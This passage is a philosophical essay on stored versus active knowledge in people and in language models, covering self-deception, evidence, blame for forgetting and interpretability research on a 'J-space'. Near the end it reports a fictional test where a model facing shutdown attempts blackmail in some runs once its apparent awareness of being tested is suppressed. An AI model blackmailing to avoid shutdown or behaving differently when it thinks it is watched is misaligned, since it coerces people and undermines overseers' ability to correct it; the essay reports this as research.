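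Weisberg and Rosenthal's jealous man helps describe these patients. Suppose an analyst convinces a patient that he resents his brother. The patient judges that he does and says so. If the analyst had good grounds, we have no reason to deny that the patient is aware of the fact, just as the cook is aware of an allergy she has never felt. But his resentment may still not be conscious, because he knows about it only as he might know about someone else's. Affirming a fact about one's own feelings, even sincerely and aloud, does not make the feelings conscious.

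### Fingarette on not spelling things out

The American philosopher Herbert Fingarette tried to explain self-deception without supposing that people persuade themselves of what they know to be false. In *Self-Deception* (1969), he compares consciousness to the skill of "spelling out" what one is engaged in, and argues that philosophers have wrongly modelled it on seeing. To spell something out is to make it explicit to oneself, usually without saying it aloud. People do not spell out most of what they do, and they need a reason to begin.

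Suppose a father favours his younger son. He pays for the younger boy's music lessons and finds reasons to make the elder wait. When his sister compares how the boys are doing, he changes the subject. On Fingarette's account, the father has a strong reason not to spell out what he is doing, because he could not accept it as part of who he thinks he is. He takes this reason into account and avoids spelling out both the favouritism and his avoidance of it. He may also need a cover story, such as that the younger boy is more musical.

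The account explains how people can avoid a fact so precisely. To change the subject at the right moment, the father must be sensitive to where the conversation is going, much as the skater was sensitive to thin ice. Unlike the skater, who could give her reason for turning, he would not say that he changed the subject because he favours one of his sons, and the suggestion might offend him.

Self-deception often involves more than failing to spell something out, though. If the father sincerely tells his sister that he treats the boys alike, he has made a false judgement as well as avoided a true one. The conflict Fingarette wanted to remove then seems to return, since the father judges to be true something he knows is false. Fingarette could reply that the father's knowledge appears in what he does, and his judgement in what he tells himself and others. People can be divided in this way, as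 the prejudiced professor was about athletes. But then the self-deceiver's standing attitudes and judgements disagree, and failing to spell things out is only part of the explanation.

### Which affirming awareness requires

These people affirm the relevant facts in different ways, if they affirm them at all:

| Person and fact | Standing belief | Judgement at the time | Open statement |
|---|---|---|---|
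| The cook who wonders whether she has confused two friends: her guest is allergic | Yes | No | No |
| Freud's dreamer: the woman is his mother | Perhaps | Judges the opposite | States the opposite |
| The patient whose analyst has convinced him: he resents his brother | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The father: he favours his younger son | Probably | No, or judges the opposite | States the opposite |

Being aware of a fact cannot require stating it openly. A spy under questioning may think only about the address he refuses to give, and nobody would say he is unaware of it. If awareness requires only standing belief, the cook is aware of the allergy and the father is probably aware that he favours one son. His wife would have this sense in mind if she told him he knew perfectly well what he was doing. If awareness requires judging at the time that the fact is true, only the convinced patient is aware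 of his fact. In this sense, the father could sincerely protest that he had never been aware of any favouritism.

The workshop speaker was conscious that time was short even between the moments when she judged that it was, because she was using the fact as a reason. Someone who would sincerely deny a fact cannot give it as her reason. The father therefore fails this test, however skilfully he avoids the subject because of what he knows, and Freud's dreamer fails it too.

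The cook doesn't deny that her guest is allergic, but she cannot yet give his allergy as her reason for putting down the jar. If her husband asks why she did, she will say "because he might be allergic". She does affirm that the guest might be allergic, and that is enough to make her go and ask. While she doubts, she is conscious that he may be allergic, but not that he is.

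## What the difference means for reasons and blame

At the stove, the cook knew about the allergy but was not conscious of it. Did she have a reason to leave out the almonds, and can the guest's sister blame her for adding them? The answers may differ, because someone can have an excellent reason to do something and a good excuse for not doing it.

If the guest had told nobody about his allergy, the allergy would still have been a reason not to serve him almonds, but the cook would not have had that reason. Silva's *Possessing reasons* gives the example of an oak that is 613 inches tall. This fact entails that the tree is between 612 and 614 inches tall, so it is a reason to believe that, but someone who merely looks at the tree does not possess this reason and is not justified in the belief.

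Schroeder (2007), in *Having reasons*, denies that having a reason consists in there being a reason and one's possessing it. The case of a guest who invents an almond allergy seems to support him. A cook who believed the guest would sensibly leave out the almonds, although there would be no allergy for her to possess as a reason. Silva allows that falsehoods may be reasons of some kind, and says his account can be read as one of objective reasons, which are facts. In the original example the cook's guest really is allergic, so it does not depend on this dispute.

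### Evidence that is out of mind

Evidentialists hold that a belief is justified when it fits the evidence the person has at the time, so they need to say what it is to have evidence. Richard Feldman gave a very restrictive answer in "Having Evidence" (1988). Perrine (2018) explains in *Evidentialism, Knowledge, and Evidence Possession* that Feldman begins with everything stored in a person's mind and holds that only what she is currently thinking of is available to her as evidence.

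On this view, what the guest told the cook was not part of the cook's evidence while she attended to the sauce. If she thought, as she stirred, that everyone would enjoy the dish, her belief might well have been justified, because nothing in her mind at the time counted against it. Yet she would have given it up as soon as anyone mentioned nuts, even though she would have learned nothing new.

A more general objection is that people would lose nearly all their justified beliefs whenever they thought about something else. Perrine knows that he lives in China and that he is over 18, even in dreamless sleep. Evidentialists usually accept that knowledge requires justification. But if his evidence is limited to what he is thinking of, he has none in dreamless sleep, so his beliefs are unjustified and he knows neither fact. Perrine says this comes too close to scepticism.

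Alvin Goldman raised the same problem of stored beliefs for internalism, the view that only what is in a person's mind can justify her beliefs. The first of Feldman and Conee's two replies, in *Internalism Defended*, is that "justified", like "belief", has two senses. In the fundamental sense, only conscious evidence justifies a belief, but a stored belief can be justified in the dispositional sense if the person also has reasons for it stored in memory.

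Goldman objects that dispositions are too easily acquired to justify beliefs. A train passenger who has just woken but has not opened his eyes is disposed to see the landscape, but this does not justify him in believing anything about it. Feldman and Conee answer that the passenger has only the means of acquiring evidence, whereas someone with a stored memory already has the evidence. That is a good answer to Goldman's example, but Perrine's objection is harder to meet. If dispositional knowledge is not really knowledge, the sleeper still doesn't know where he lives. If it is, people know a great deal that is not justified in the fundamental sense. Feldman and Conee could say that dispositional knowledge needs only dispositional justification. But then most of what anyone knows would not need to be justified in the other sense, so it is hard to see why that sense should be the fundamental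 one.

Their second, simpler reply is that if stored beliefs can be justified, other stored beliefs and memories can help to justify them. It is hard to say which ones. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evidentialism* has an example that suggests counting all of them includes too much. Fifteen years ago a man heard reliable testimony that one newscaster, Mick Stuppagin, almost always gets the news wrong. The information is still in his memory, but he cannot recall it. When asked today, he says Stuppagin is probably reliable, since most newscasters are. If everything stored counts as evidence, his belief is unjustified, even though he could not discover why through any amount of honest reflection.

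Kevin McCain proposes a middle course, on which a person has information as evidence about a question if she is aware of it now or is disposed to bring it to mind when she reflects on that question. This gives a sensible verdict on both cases. The man cannot recall the testimony about Stuppagin, so it is not part of his evidence. The cook would have thought of the allergy if she had asked herself whether everyone could eat the dish, so she had evidence that one guest could not, even while thinking they would all enjoy it.

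Perrine objects that what comes to mind can depend on a person's faults. He imagines a scholar whose studies strongly support a conclusion, but who thinks only of his prejudices when he asks himself why it is true. The studies still seem to be part of his evidence, since he could summarise them for a court. Perrine then considers requiring only that the person be able to bring the information to mind by reflecting. But this excludes Hal, a man with mental handicaps who can't follow a train of thought. If someone asks Hal where his sister lives, he remembers visiting her in Nashville and says so. Both examples suggest that it should not matter whether a person retrieves a memory by reflecting or by answering someone else's question. That makes the question one of degree again, since some memories return after a single word and others only after years of therapy.

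The justification for a stored belief may not depend on evidence the person can easily retrieve. The cook might forget who told her about the allergy and still know about it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemology of Memory* describes a popular view, preservationism, on which a belief that was justified when formed stays justified for as long as the person keeps it, unless she gains reasons against it. Feldman and Conee would say instead that the cook has other evidence, such as her knowledge that her memory is usually right. On either account, she can be justified in believing something without thinking of any grounds for it.

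### Possessing a fact as a reason

According to Silva, a person possesses a fact as a reason for doing something if and only if she is in a position to be aware of the fact and is reliably able to use it as a reason for doing that thing. She does not have to be aware of the fact already.

Clayton Littlejohn holds that a person possesses only the facts she knows. He imagines Agnes, who is connected to a machine that feeds her false experiences. It seems to her that her brother is graduating, and by coincidence he is crossing the stage at that moment. She is happy because she believes he is graduating, but his graduation is not her reason for being happy, since the machine has cut her off from it. Silva agrees, and says that Agnes isn't in a position to be aware of the graduation either.

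Errol Lord thinks that requiring knowledge is too strict, and that being in a position to know is enough. Silva illustrates this with a carpet that has equal numbers of squares in seven colours, two of them shades of blue. A dinner guest stares at it while absorbed in conversation and forms no beliefs about it. Silva says that the guest is unjustified in not believing that there are more blue squares than squares of any other colour. This is doubtful, because the guest doesn't need to have any belief about the carpet. The example would be more convincing if the guest absently believed that no colour was more common than another, since the evidence against this would be in front of him.

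Silva goes further than Lord and holds that people can possess facts they are not even in a position to know. In one of his cases, psychologists teach a man some facts about Germany and show him what follows from them. Before he has time to believe the conclusion, they falsely tell him that they made the facts up. Because the lie would always come first, he is never in a position to know the conclusion, but Silva says that for an instant he is aware of it and has it as a reason to begin changing his mind. A reason he has so briefly could make very little difference, so the driver who happens to look at a real barn among fakes is a better example. Even if he does not know that it is a barn, the fact that it is one seems to be a reason he has to run towards it when he needs shelter.

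The three views differ on variations of the dinner story. In the original, the cook knows about the allergy, so she passes all three tests. Suppose instead the guest never told her, but wears a bracelet engraved "nut allergy", which she sees but doesn't read as he hands her the plates. Or suppose everyone else in his circle has been inventing allergies as a joke, and she happened to ask the only honest one.

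| Does she possess the fact? | If she must know it | If she must be in a position to know it | If she must be in a position to be aware of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The cook is told and it slips her mind | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The cook sees the bracelet but does not read it | No | Yes | Yes |
| The cook asks the one honest guest | No | No | Yes |
| Agnes in the machine | No | No | No |

The cook who asked the honest guest seems to have had a reason to leave out the almonds. But Littlejohn can reply that she knew he had said he was allergic, and that this gave her enough reason. Similarly, the driver knows that the building looks like a barn. So these cases support Silva only if the cook's reasons must include the allergy itself, and not just the guest's remark. When asked for their reasons, people do normally cite the fact itself, though they answer the same way when they turn out to be wrong.

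Silva's wider view also has trouble with lotteries. If the holder of a losing ticket is aware, before she hears the result, that it has lost, she may possess that fact as a reason. Silva says a thoughtful person also has reason to think she can't know the result yet, which prevents her from having sufficient reason to believe that the ticket has lost. That explains why she should not believe it has lost, but it is less clear that it explains why she should not throw the ticket away.

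The requirement that a person be able to use the fact comes from another kind of case. In Lord's example, a waiter tells Lois that her fish contains salmonella, but a renowned food scientist has assured her that salmonella is harmless. She knows the fish contains salmonella and still eats it rationally, because she can't see how that fact bears on eating it. The cook could see how the fact about nuts mattered, because she knew what nuts do to people who are allergic to them.

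Whether the cook was "reliably able" to use what she knew when it did not cross her mind depends on what "able" means. Silva suggests that someone can keep the ability to hit baseballs in a snowstorm that prevents her from hitting any. He makes the comparison to address a different problem, that ancient slaveholders may have been unable to treat the harm they did as a reason to stop, and yet should have stopped. But it also fits the cook, who kept her ability while the sauce distracted her. On this reading, she had a decisive reason to leave out the almonds. If "able" meant able at that moment, without a reminder, she would have lost the reason whenever she stopped thinking about it, and Silva's account would be nearly as restrictive as Feldman's.

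So possessing a reason does not require activation, although acting for that reason does. This also leaves room for an excuse, and Silva himself says the guest who fails to form the belief about the carpet would normally be excusable.

### The dog in the hot car

George Sher's *Who Knew?* (2009) is about people who do wrong without being aware of it at the time. In one case, Alessandra drives to school on a hot day to collect her children and leaves the family dog in the van. Collecting them has never taken long, but this time she walks into a quarrel that takes hours to sort out, and she forgets the dog. When she returns, it is unconscious from the heat.

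Alessandra knew all along where the dog was, and almost any mention of it would have sent her running to the car park. Many people would blame her, and she would probably blame herself. Michael Zimmerman's "Moral Responsibility and Ignorance" (1997) contains an argument that they would be mistaken. In outline:

1. A person who does wrong without realising it is to blame only if she is to blame for not realising it.
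2. She can't simply choose what to realise, so she is to blame for this only if she is to blame for something she did or failed to do earlier.
3. If she didn't realise that the earlier conduct was wrong either, the same question arises about that.
4. So blame must eventually trace back to something she did while believing that it was wrong.

Zimmerman thinks that this belief must be occurrent. Someone who does not have a belief in mind cannot decide to heed or defy it, so it plays no part in why she acts. When Alessandra locked the van, she expected to be back in a few minutes and did not think that she was doing anything wrong. She is not to blame unless some earlier misdeed led to her forgetting, and the same is true of the cook.

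The argument is persuasive if one grants the first two premises, and it explains why forgetting seems much less wicked than cruelty. But the claim about occurrent belief assumes that what a person knows can affect her decisions only when she is thinking of it. The skater and the workshop speaker are counterexamples. Suppose a man at a party tells a funny story that a friend told him in confidence. He lowers his voice each time she walks past because he knows the story is a secret. He is enjoying his audience and never thinks that he is doing wrong, though he would admit it if challenged. Zimmerman must excuse him unless he consciously believed at some point that he was doing wrong, but few people would accept that he is blameless because he was enjoying himself too much to think about it.

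Tracing blame backwards can also produce an unfair ranking. Imagine two cooks whose guests tell them about allergies. The first thinks "I ought to write that down", can't be bothered, and later forgets. The second forgets too, but it never occurs to her to write anything down for anyone's sake. On Zimmerman's view, only the first can be to blame, although the second takes less care of her guests.

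### Levy and Sher on forgetting

Neil Levy, in *Consciousness and Moral Responsibility* (2014), also makes awareness a condition of blame, but he requires awareness of the facts that give an act its moral significance, not a belief that the act is wrong. The information must be guiding what the person does, and it must be personally available, meaning that she could easily retrieve it for use in reasoning given a wide range of ordinary cues, even if she isn't thinking about it at the time. Drawing on the global workspace theory, Levy argues that when information is available throughout the mind, a person can check what she is doing against everything else she cares about, so her act expresses her values as a whole. A sleepwalker can't check his movements in this way, even though they may respond to the furniture around him.

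The man at the party meets both of Levy's conditions, so Levy can blame him but Zimmerman cannot. Alessandra meets only the first. She could have effortlessly retrieved the fact that the dog was in the van, but it guided nothing she did while she argued with the teachers. Levy's requirement thus excuses her for those hours and the cook for the moment with the jar.

Levy's condition treats stored knowledge that fails to become active as if it were absent, which puts the cook, at that moment, in the same position as a stranger who had never heard of the allergy. The guest's sister would be unlikely to accept that, since she is angry precisely because the cook had been told. The condition is right if blame is for what a person's conduct expresses, but people also blame one another for falling short of reasonable expectations, and they expect more of someone who knows.

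Sher builds this expectation into his account. He holds that a person can be responsible for a wrong she was unaware of if she had evidence that the act was wrong, should have recognised this by a standard that applied to her, and failed to do so because of the attitudes and traits that make her the person she is. If Alessandra forgot the dog because she throws herself into any quarrel that concerns her children, the lapse would be hers in a way that one caused by a blow to the head would not be.

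Sher's account works only if a person can have evidence she isn't thinking of. If Alessandra had only the evidence she was thinking of, she had none about the dog during the quarrel, so she had nothing to overlook. On McCain's view she did have that evidence, because she would have remembered the dog if she had asked herself whether it was safe to stay.

Sher's account also assumes that whether knowledge becomes active depends largely on what a person is like. The psychology of memory only partly supports this, because retrieval also depends on cues and, in ACT-R, partly on chance. Two equally devoted owners might go through the same quarrel, and one might remember the dog only because a child in the corridor was holding a lead. If Sher blames the other owner, he blames her for lacking a cue. If he excuses her because her character did not cause the lapse, he may have to excuse many ordinary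 cases of forgetting, since it will often be impossible to tell whether character caused them.

We can take account of these facts about memory without excusing everyone who forgets, because people can arrange reminders in advance. Suppose the guest mentioned his allergy when he accepted the invitation. The cook was then conscious that he was allergic and that she would be cooking for him, and she could have put a note on the jar. Her failure to do so meets Levy's conditions if what he had just told her was still guiding what she did, for instance as she chose a menu. It meets Zimmerman's only if she also thought it was wrong to leave remembering to chance. Alessandra had less warning when she locked the van, since collecting the children had never taken long, though on such a hot day she might have allowed for a delay.

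How much the cook should have done depends on how dangerous the allergy was and on how well she knew her own memory. If she had forgotten such things before, the sister has a fair complaint, but mainly about what the cook failed to do in the week before the dinner. The complaint would be different and much more serious if the allergy had come to mind as the cook held the jar and she had added the almonds anyway.

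## Stored and active information in language models

While the cook was busy with her sauce, nobody could have looked into her brain and found her knowledge of the allergy. Researchers can get closer to this with a language model, the kind of program that runs chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. If they have a copy of the model, they can read every number in it, change some of them and ask the same question again. Here, saying that a model "stores" a fact means only that training has left it able to produce that fact in answer to some question, not that it believes anything.

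### Weights and activations

A language model takes in text and calculates what is likely to come next. It first splits the text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and converts each token into a long list of numbers, called a vector. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. In each layer, a component called attention copies information from earlier tokens to later ones, and another, the multilayer perceptron (MLP), processes each token's vector separately. Both add their results to the vector already there. After the last layer, the model converts the final token's vector into a score for every token in its vocabulary. It picks one with a high score, adds it to the text and runs the calculation again.

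A language model computes with two kinds of numbers, weights and activations. Suppose one small unit in the model multiplies its first input by 2 and its second by −1, adds the results, and outputs the total, or zero if the total is negative. For inputs of 3 and 1 it outputs 5, and for inputs of 1 and 3 it outputs 0. The 2 and the −1 are weights. Training sets them, and they then stay the same for every text. A large model has many billions of them. The 5 and the 0 are activations, which the model computes afresh for each text.

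A language model's weights persist between conversations and when the model isn't running. Philosophers therefore compare them with standing knowledge, such as a cook's knowledge of an allergy while she is asleep. They compare activations, which the model computes as it runs, with occurrent states, such as the cook's thought of the allergy. Dehaene and Naccache similarly distinguish latent information in the brain's connections from active patterns of firing.

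### One fact from prompt to answer

Suppose someone types "The Eiffel Tower is in" and a language model adds "Paris". The prompt did not mention Paris, so the model's weights must have supplied it. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng and colleagues (2022) tried to find out which weights. They ran similar prompts through GPT-2 XL and added random noise to the vectors for the subject of the sentence, so that the model no longer gave the right answer. They then restored the original activations a few at a time to see which would bring the answer back. Activations in the middle layers at the subject's last token ("Tower") were especially effective, and the MLPs there seemed to account for most of the effect. Altering the weights of a single MLP could make a model continue as if the Eiffel Tower were in Rome.

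Geva and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, blocked attention between chosen tokens to find when information moves between them. They found that the vector at the subject's last token first accumulates many pieces of information related to the subject. Meanwhile, the prompt's last token receives information about which attribute of the subject is needed, and attention then extracts that attribute from the subject's vector.

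Neel Nanda, who leads research on the inner workings of language models at Google DeepMind, later gave much the same account in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026). His example is "Michael Jordan plays the sport of". At "Jordan", the model combines the current token with the information that the previous one was "Michael", and the MLPs use the combination as a key to look up "basketball", but also "Chicago" and much else. The model cannot yet pick out the sport, because "plays the sport of" comes later in the sentence. In the same way, the vector at "Tower" probably carries information about Paris, iron and tourists before the model gets to "is in". The name works rather like a cue in ACT-R, since it brings up whatever training has linked with it, whether or not it is relevant.

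There is less support for the idea that each fact has its own location. Hase and colleagues (2023) found in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* that the layers Meng's method picks out are a poor guide to which layers to edit to change a fact. Editing other layers often worked as well or better. A successful edit at one layer therefore does not show that the fact is stored there.

### Facts that a model stores but does not use

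Models can store a fact and still fail to produce it when it is needed. Berglund and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, asked GPT-4 to name the parents of celebrities, and it answered correctly 79 per cent of the time. It named Mary Lee Pfeiffer as Tom Cruise's mother, for instance. For the pairs it had got right, they then gave it the parent's name and asked for the famous child. It answered correctly only 33 per cent of the time.

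GPT-4's training data may just have contained more about Tom Cruise than about his mother. To rule this out, Berglund and colleagues trained other models on invented facts, such as that Uriah Hawthorne composed a work called *Abyssal Melodies*. When asked who fitted a description, models trained only on sentences that put the name first were no more likely to give the right name than a random one. But models could easily infer the reverse when the original sentence was in the prompt.

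Nanda's account of recall suggests why. Training on sentences about Tom Cruise makes his name a key that retrieves his mother's name, but not the reverse. In Tulving and Pearlstone's terms, the fact is available but accessible only from his name. People have a milder form of this problem, for example when they try to recite the alphabet backwards. The figures are for models from 2023. A correct answer about Mary Lee Pfeiffer from a newer model would prove little, because so many people have since written about this example with her name first.

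A model may also store two facts without combining them. Balesni and colleagues (2024), in *The Two-Hop Curse*, trained GPT-4o and a smaller model, Llama 3 8B, on invented facts about who was married to whom and where each person was born. The models could then answer questions about each fact, and could say where someone's wife was born if they first wrote down her name. When they had to answer immediately and the two facts came from separate training documents, they did no better than chance. They did succeed in some cases where one fact was invented and they had learnt the other in their ordinary training.

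The order of the layers may explain part of this. By the time a model has identified the wife, the vector may have passed the layers that could look up her birthplace. Biran and colleagues (2024), in *Hopping Too Late*, tested this idea by feeding activations from a later layer back into an earlier one. For up to 66 per cent of the questions the model had got wrong, at least one such transfer produced the right answer. They tried many transfers for each question, so the result does not mean that a single transfer would fix two thirds of the errors. It does suggest that the second fact was often stored in layers the vector had already passed. Writing down the wife's name has a similar effect, because the name becomes a new token that is processed from the first layer.

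Recent models do better. Nanda says the most advanced ones can go through two or three steps without writing anything down. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a set of 50 two-step questions, and it answered nearly all of them. But the questions were about familiar facts, such as how many legs a spider has, so the results don't show that a current model could combine two facts that appeared only once each, in different training documents.

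Some facts that a model stores seem not to reach its answers, even when the question is direct. Gekhman and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, measured this by comparing two ways of ranking possible answers to a question. One uses the probability that the model assigns to each answer. The other uses a probe, a simple classifier trained to predict from the model's activations whether an answer is correct. Each method's score is the proportion of pairs, each with one right and one wrong answer, in which it ranks the right one higher. For example, if a question has one right answer and four wrong ones, and the model's probabilities rank the right answer above two of the wrong ones, the score is 0.5. If the probe ranks it above all four, the score is 1. Gekhman and colleagues call this gap hidden knowledge.

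They tested three openly available models and found hidden knowledge in all of them. On average, the probe scored 40 per cent higher. In an extreme case, the probe ranked the answers perfectly, but the model never produced the right one in 1,000 attempts. This may partly reflect the difference between recognising an answer and recalling it, since the probe only scores answers that have already been supplied. Kate, the panicking examinee, might also have picked 1603 from a list. But this difference cannot explain the gap between the two scores, because both methods rank the same answers.

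A probe can read information that the model never uses. A mechanic can tell how fast an engine is running from its noise, but the noise does not drive the wheels. The probe in *Inside-Out* learnt to tell right answers from wrong ones by training on examples of both, and the model's own output stage may have no comparable way to do this. To find out whether a model uses some information, researchers have to change that information inside the model and see what happens to the output.

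### Information that a model is ready to put into words

Gurnee and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, did this on a large scale. They wanted to find activations that make a model ready to say a word, whether or not it goes on to say it. Their method, the Jacobian lens or J-lens, measures how a small change to a vector in one layer affects what the model says at that point or later. For each layer ℓ they calculated

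J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t

Here h_ℓ,t is the vector in layer ℓ at token t, and h_final,t′ is the last layer's vector at the same token or a later one. The average covers many positions in 1,000 texts. Averaging matters because a change might make "spider" more likely in a single text for an accidental reason, while a change that does so on average across many texts has a more general connection with saying "spider".

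Multiplying a vector by J_ℓ and then applying the model's usual final step, which turns a vector into scores for words, gives a ranked list of the words that the vector disposes the model to say. When Claude Opus 4.5 was given the sum (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the top entry in successive layers was 21, then 42, then 49, although only 49 appeared in the answer. When Sonnet 4.5 was told to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying a sentence about an old painting, "orange" topped the list partway through the word "crookedly".

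The method assigns each word a direction in each layer. The "J-space" is the set of vectors formed by adding a few of these directions, usually no more than 25. It accounts for less than a tenth of the variation in any layer's activations, and it has meaningful contents only from about a third of the way through the model until shortly before the end.

Gurnee and colleagues then changed these contents. Sonnet 4.5 completes the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" with "8". The researchers measured how far the activations pointed in the "spider" and "ant" directions, swapped the two amounts, and left everything else unchanged. The model then answered "6". Similar swaps, with the replacement chosen at random from the same category, produced the answer that matched the replacement for 70 per cent of the 50 two-step questions in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and for 54 per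 cent in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

Swapping the intermediate step, "spider", took effect earlier in the model than swapping the answer, "8". That would be hard to explain if the first swap worked only because the "spider" direction contained a little of the answer.

Intervening on the part of the activation outside the J-space was less effective. Gurnee and colleagues obtained representations of various concepts without using the J-lens, split each into a part inside the J-space and a part outside it, and swapped the parts separately.

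| What the model had to do | Swap inside the J-space | Swap outside it |
|---|---|---|
| Name an item it had chosen from a category, such as a sport | 59% | 5% |
| Answer a question that needs an unstated intermediate step | 61% | 28% |

The first row counts trials in which the new item became one of the model's five most likely answers, and the second counts trials in which the new answer became the most likely. In both experiments, the part outside the J-space contained most of the variation but had much less effect than the part inside it. When Gurnee and colleagues held the relevant J-space contents fixed, the 28 per cent fell to 6 per cent, so some of the outside part's effect passed through the J-space.

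### Tasks that do not need it

These results would be little evidence of a special kind of access if the J-space held everything that mattered to a model's output. Gurnee and colleagues therefore looked for information that a model uses through the J-space in one task but without it in another. They gave Sonnet 4.5 passages in Spanish and other languages and swapped the language's name in the J-space, for example from Spanish to French. When asked which language a Spanish passage was in, the model now answered French, and when asked for a famous author in that language, it named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish.

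Another experiment used passages with lines of roughly equal length. A model that continues such a passage has to keep track of the number of characters to break the lines at the right place. Sonnet 4.5 did this without any numbers appearing in the J-space. When the experimenters asked it how long a line was, numbers did appear, and swapping those in the forties for numbers in the sixties changed its answer from 46 to 65. The same swap did not change where it broke the lines.

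These results resemble the masked-priming experiments, in which a number that people could not report still prepared their hands to move. Another result resembles the experiment in which people had to see the word RED or GREEN to expect the opposite colour. Gurnee and colleagues described croissants, the Louvre and an iron tower to Claude, and asked it to name either the country or a different one. Removing the "France" direction from the early part of the J-space's range barely affected Claude's ability to name France, but made it about five times as likely to say "France" when asked for a different country. So the model seems to have needed this information to suppress an obvious response, just as, on Dehaene and Naccache's account, the cook needed to be conscious of the allergy to depart from her usual recipe.

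A broader intervention removed the ten most active word directions at every token across a band of layers, except those for words the model was about to say. In its strongest form, this reduced Sonnet 4.5's accuracy on two-step questions almost to zero. The model could still judge whether a review was favourable, find an answer in a passage and answer multiple-choice questions about as well as before. It did much worse at decoding ciphers, summarising and writing sonnets. Its performance on mathematical problems fell less when it wrote out its working, presumably because it then had to hold less in its activations.

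Recall of single facts does not fit neatly into this division. Gurnee and colleagues list one-step recall among the tasks that do not require the J-space, and the multiple-choice scores support this. Yet the model's score fell substantially on TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions without answer options. People can often recognize a name they could not have produced, and something similar may be true of the model. Or, because many trivia questions describe a person or place indirectly, the model may have to identify it before recalling the answer. The experiment does not distinguish between these explanations, nor does it show that completing "The Eiffel Tower is in" never involves the J-space.

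The contents of the J-space can also affect whether a model behaves harmfully. In a fictional test, Sonnet 4.5 works as an email assistant and learns that an executive who plans to shut it down is having an affair. While the model read the emails, the J-lens showed words such as "fake" and "fictional", and the model did not attempt blackmail in any of 180 runs. When Gurnee and colleagues removed these and related words from the J-space, the model remarked on being tested in 3 per cent of runs, down from 71 per cent, and attempted blackmail in 13 of 180. It still refused in most of the remaining runs, often saying that blackmail is wrong, so its apparent recognition of the test only partly explains why it refrains from blackmail.

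### What the study claims and what critics dispute

Gurnee and colleagues conclude that language models have a small, privileged set of representations that they can report, control and reason with, in addition to much more automatic processing. They compare this set to the global workspace that some neuroscientists believe the brain has. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, likens the contents of this set to a deliberate plan about where to go shopping, and the automatic processing to the adjustments a reader makes to keep their posture without noticing.

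They say that they are concerned with access consciousness in Block's sense and take no position on phenomenal consciousness, that is, on whether models have experiences. They also do not claim that models have every feature of a global workspace, since they found no clearly separate modules for it to connect, and information passes through the layers in one direction instead of circulating as it does in the brain. The J-lens is only an approximation. It has no single entry for a concept that takes several tokens to name, it does not show how concepts fit together, and some of its lists make no sense to a reader.

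Anthropic invited outside researchers to comment on the paper. Nanda reproduced the central results on Qwen 3.6 27B, a model from another company. This matters because Gurnee and colleagues had mostly studied their own employer's models. He is persuaded that models have a kind of working memory for intermediate results and that the J-lens gives imperfect access to it. He is less sure about the more detailed claims about its structure, some of which may have other explanations or may not hold for other models. He takes no firm position on whether it resembles a global workspace.

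Patrick Butlin and three other researchers on AI consciousness accept the evidence for a set of representations with special uses, but doubt that it establishes a workspace. Some representations might be available for arithmetic and others for creative writing, each through its own mechanism and with little influence on one another. The J-lens would find them all because it picks out anything that affects later words, which would also explain why its directions have unusually wide effects. Butlin and colleagues would expect a workspace to have shared mechanisms that control what enters it and how its contents affect the rest of the model. They regard the present evidence for such mechanisms as suggestive. For example, certain attention components copy J-space contents forward more faithfully than other information. When experimenters planted a concept in a model's activations, disabling these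 components reduced how often the model reported it from 54 to 9 per cent.

Dehaene and Naccache, whose theory inspired the study, are more enthusiastic. They were at first troubled that the J-space seemed to hold about 25 items, when people can keep only three or four in working memory. However, many of the 25 words overlap in meaning. When a model read a list of unrelated words, only about six were present at once, and only one or two in a single layer. Dehaene and Naccache also wanted evidence of "ignition", the sudden all-or-nothing change that they think occurs when information enters consciousness. Gurnee and colleagues then gave a model artificial blends of two country names. Early layers reflected the proportions of the blend, while later ones settled on one country or the other. Dehaene and Naccache find this encouraging but still think it is unclear whether the J-space has limits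 like those of the human workspace.

The most hostile response is The Intrinsic Perspective's *Anthropic runs like Wile E. Coyote into the brick wall*, which complains that experiments on language models are very hard to control, that the paper is unlikely to go through peer review, and that the J-space is an "unfalsifiable" way of tracking consciousness. It is somewhat circular to define a set of activations by their effect on words and then find that they affect what a model reports. But much of the other evidence is not circular, because the definition does not guarantee that the same directions will carry the steps of a silent calculation, or that changing them will leave the line breaks unaffected. The criticism is stronger against anyone who treats the J-space as a measure of experience, which Gurnee and colleagues do not. Hugging Face's *J-Space*, which reproduces a small example on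 an open model, concludes that the findings neither demonstrate subjective experience nor rule it out.

### How far the comparison holds

A standard language model uses all its weights for every token, including the ones that help it to place the Eiffel Tower, even when it is writing a recipe for soup. (Some large models divide part of their weights among "experts" and use only a few of these at a time.) The tower's location need not affect the recipe, though. On Nanda's account, the relevant MLPs need something like the tower's name as a key, and without it they should contribute next to nothing about Paris. Armstrong's comparison with information that a computer is not using therefore suits the fact about the tower, but not the weights that store it.

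The information in a model's activations also varies in whether it affects the output and whether it is available for report and reasoning. At the word "Jordan", a model may compute "Chicago" and never use it. While continuing a Spanish passage, it can have "Spanish" in its J-space, although replacing that word makes no difference to the continuation. A character count that never enters the J-space determines where a line ends. If "occurrent" means only that something is going on now, all three qualify. If it means that the information is guiding what the model does, the count qualifies but "Chicago" does not. If it means that the information is ready for report and reasoning, "Spanish" qualifies but the count does not, at least until someone asks for it.

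The text that a model has already read or written also serves as a kind of memory. During a conversation, the model keeps some of the activations it computed for earlier tokens, and attention can use them however far back those tokens are. If a user tells a model that her guest is allergic to nuts, it can take this into account fifty messages later, even if nuts don't come up in the latest message. The information is held in the stored activations rather than in the weights, which have not changed, and it need not affect what the model is computing at a given moment. Human memory may work similarly. Gurnee and colleagues mention theories that people briefly hold information in temporary changes to the connections between neurons, without continuous firing.

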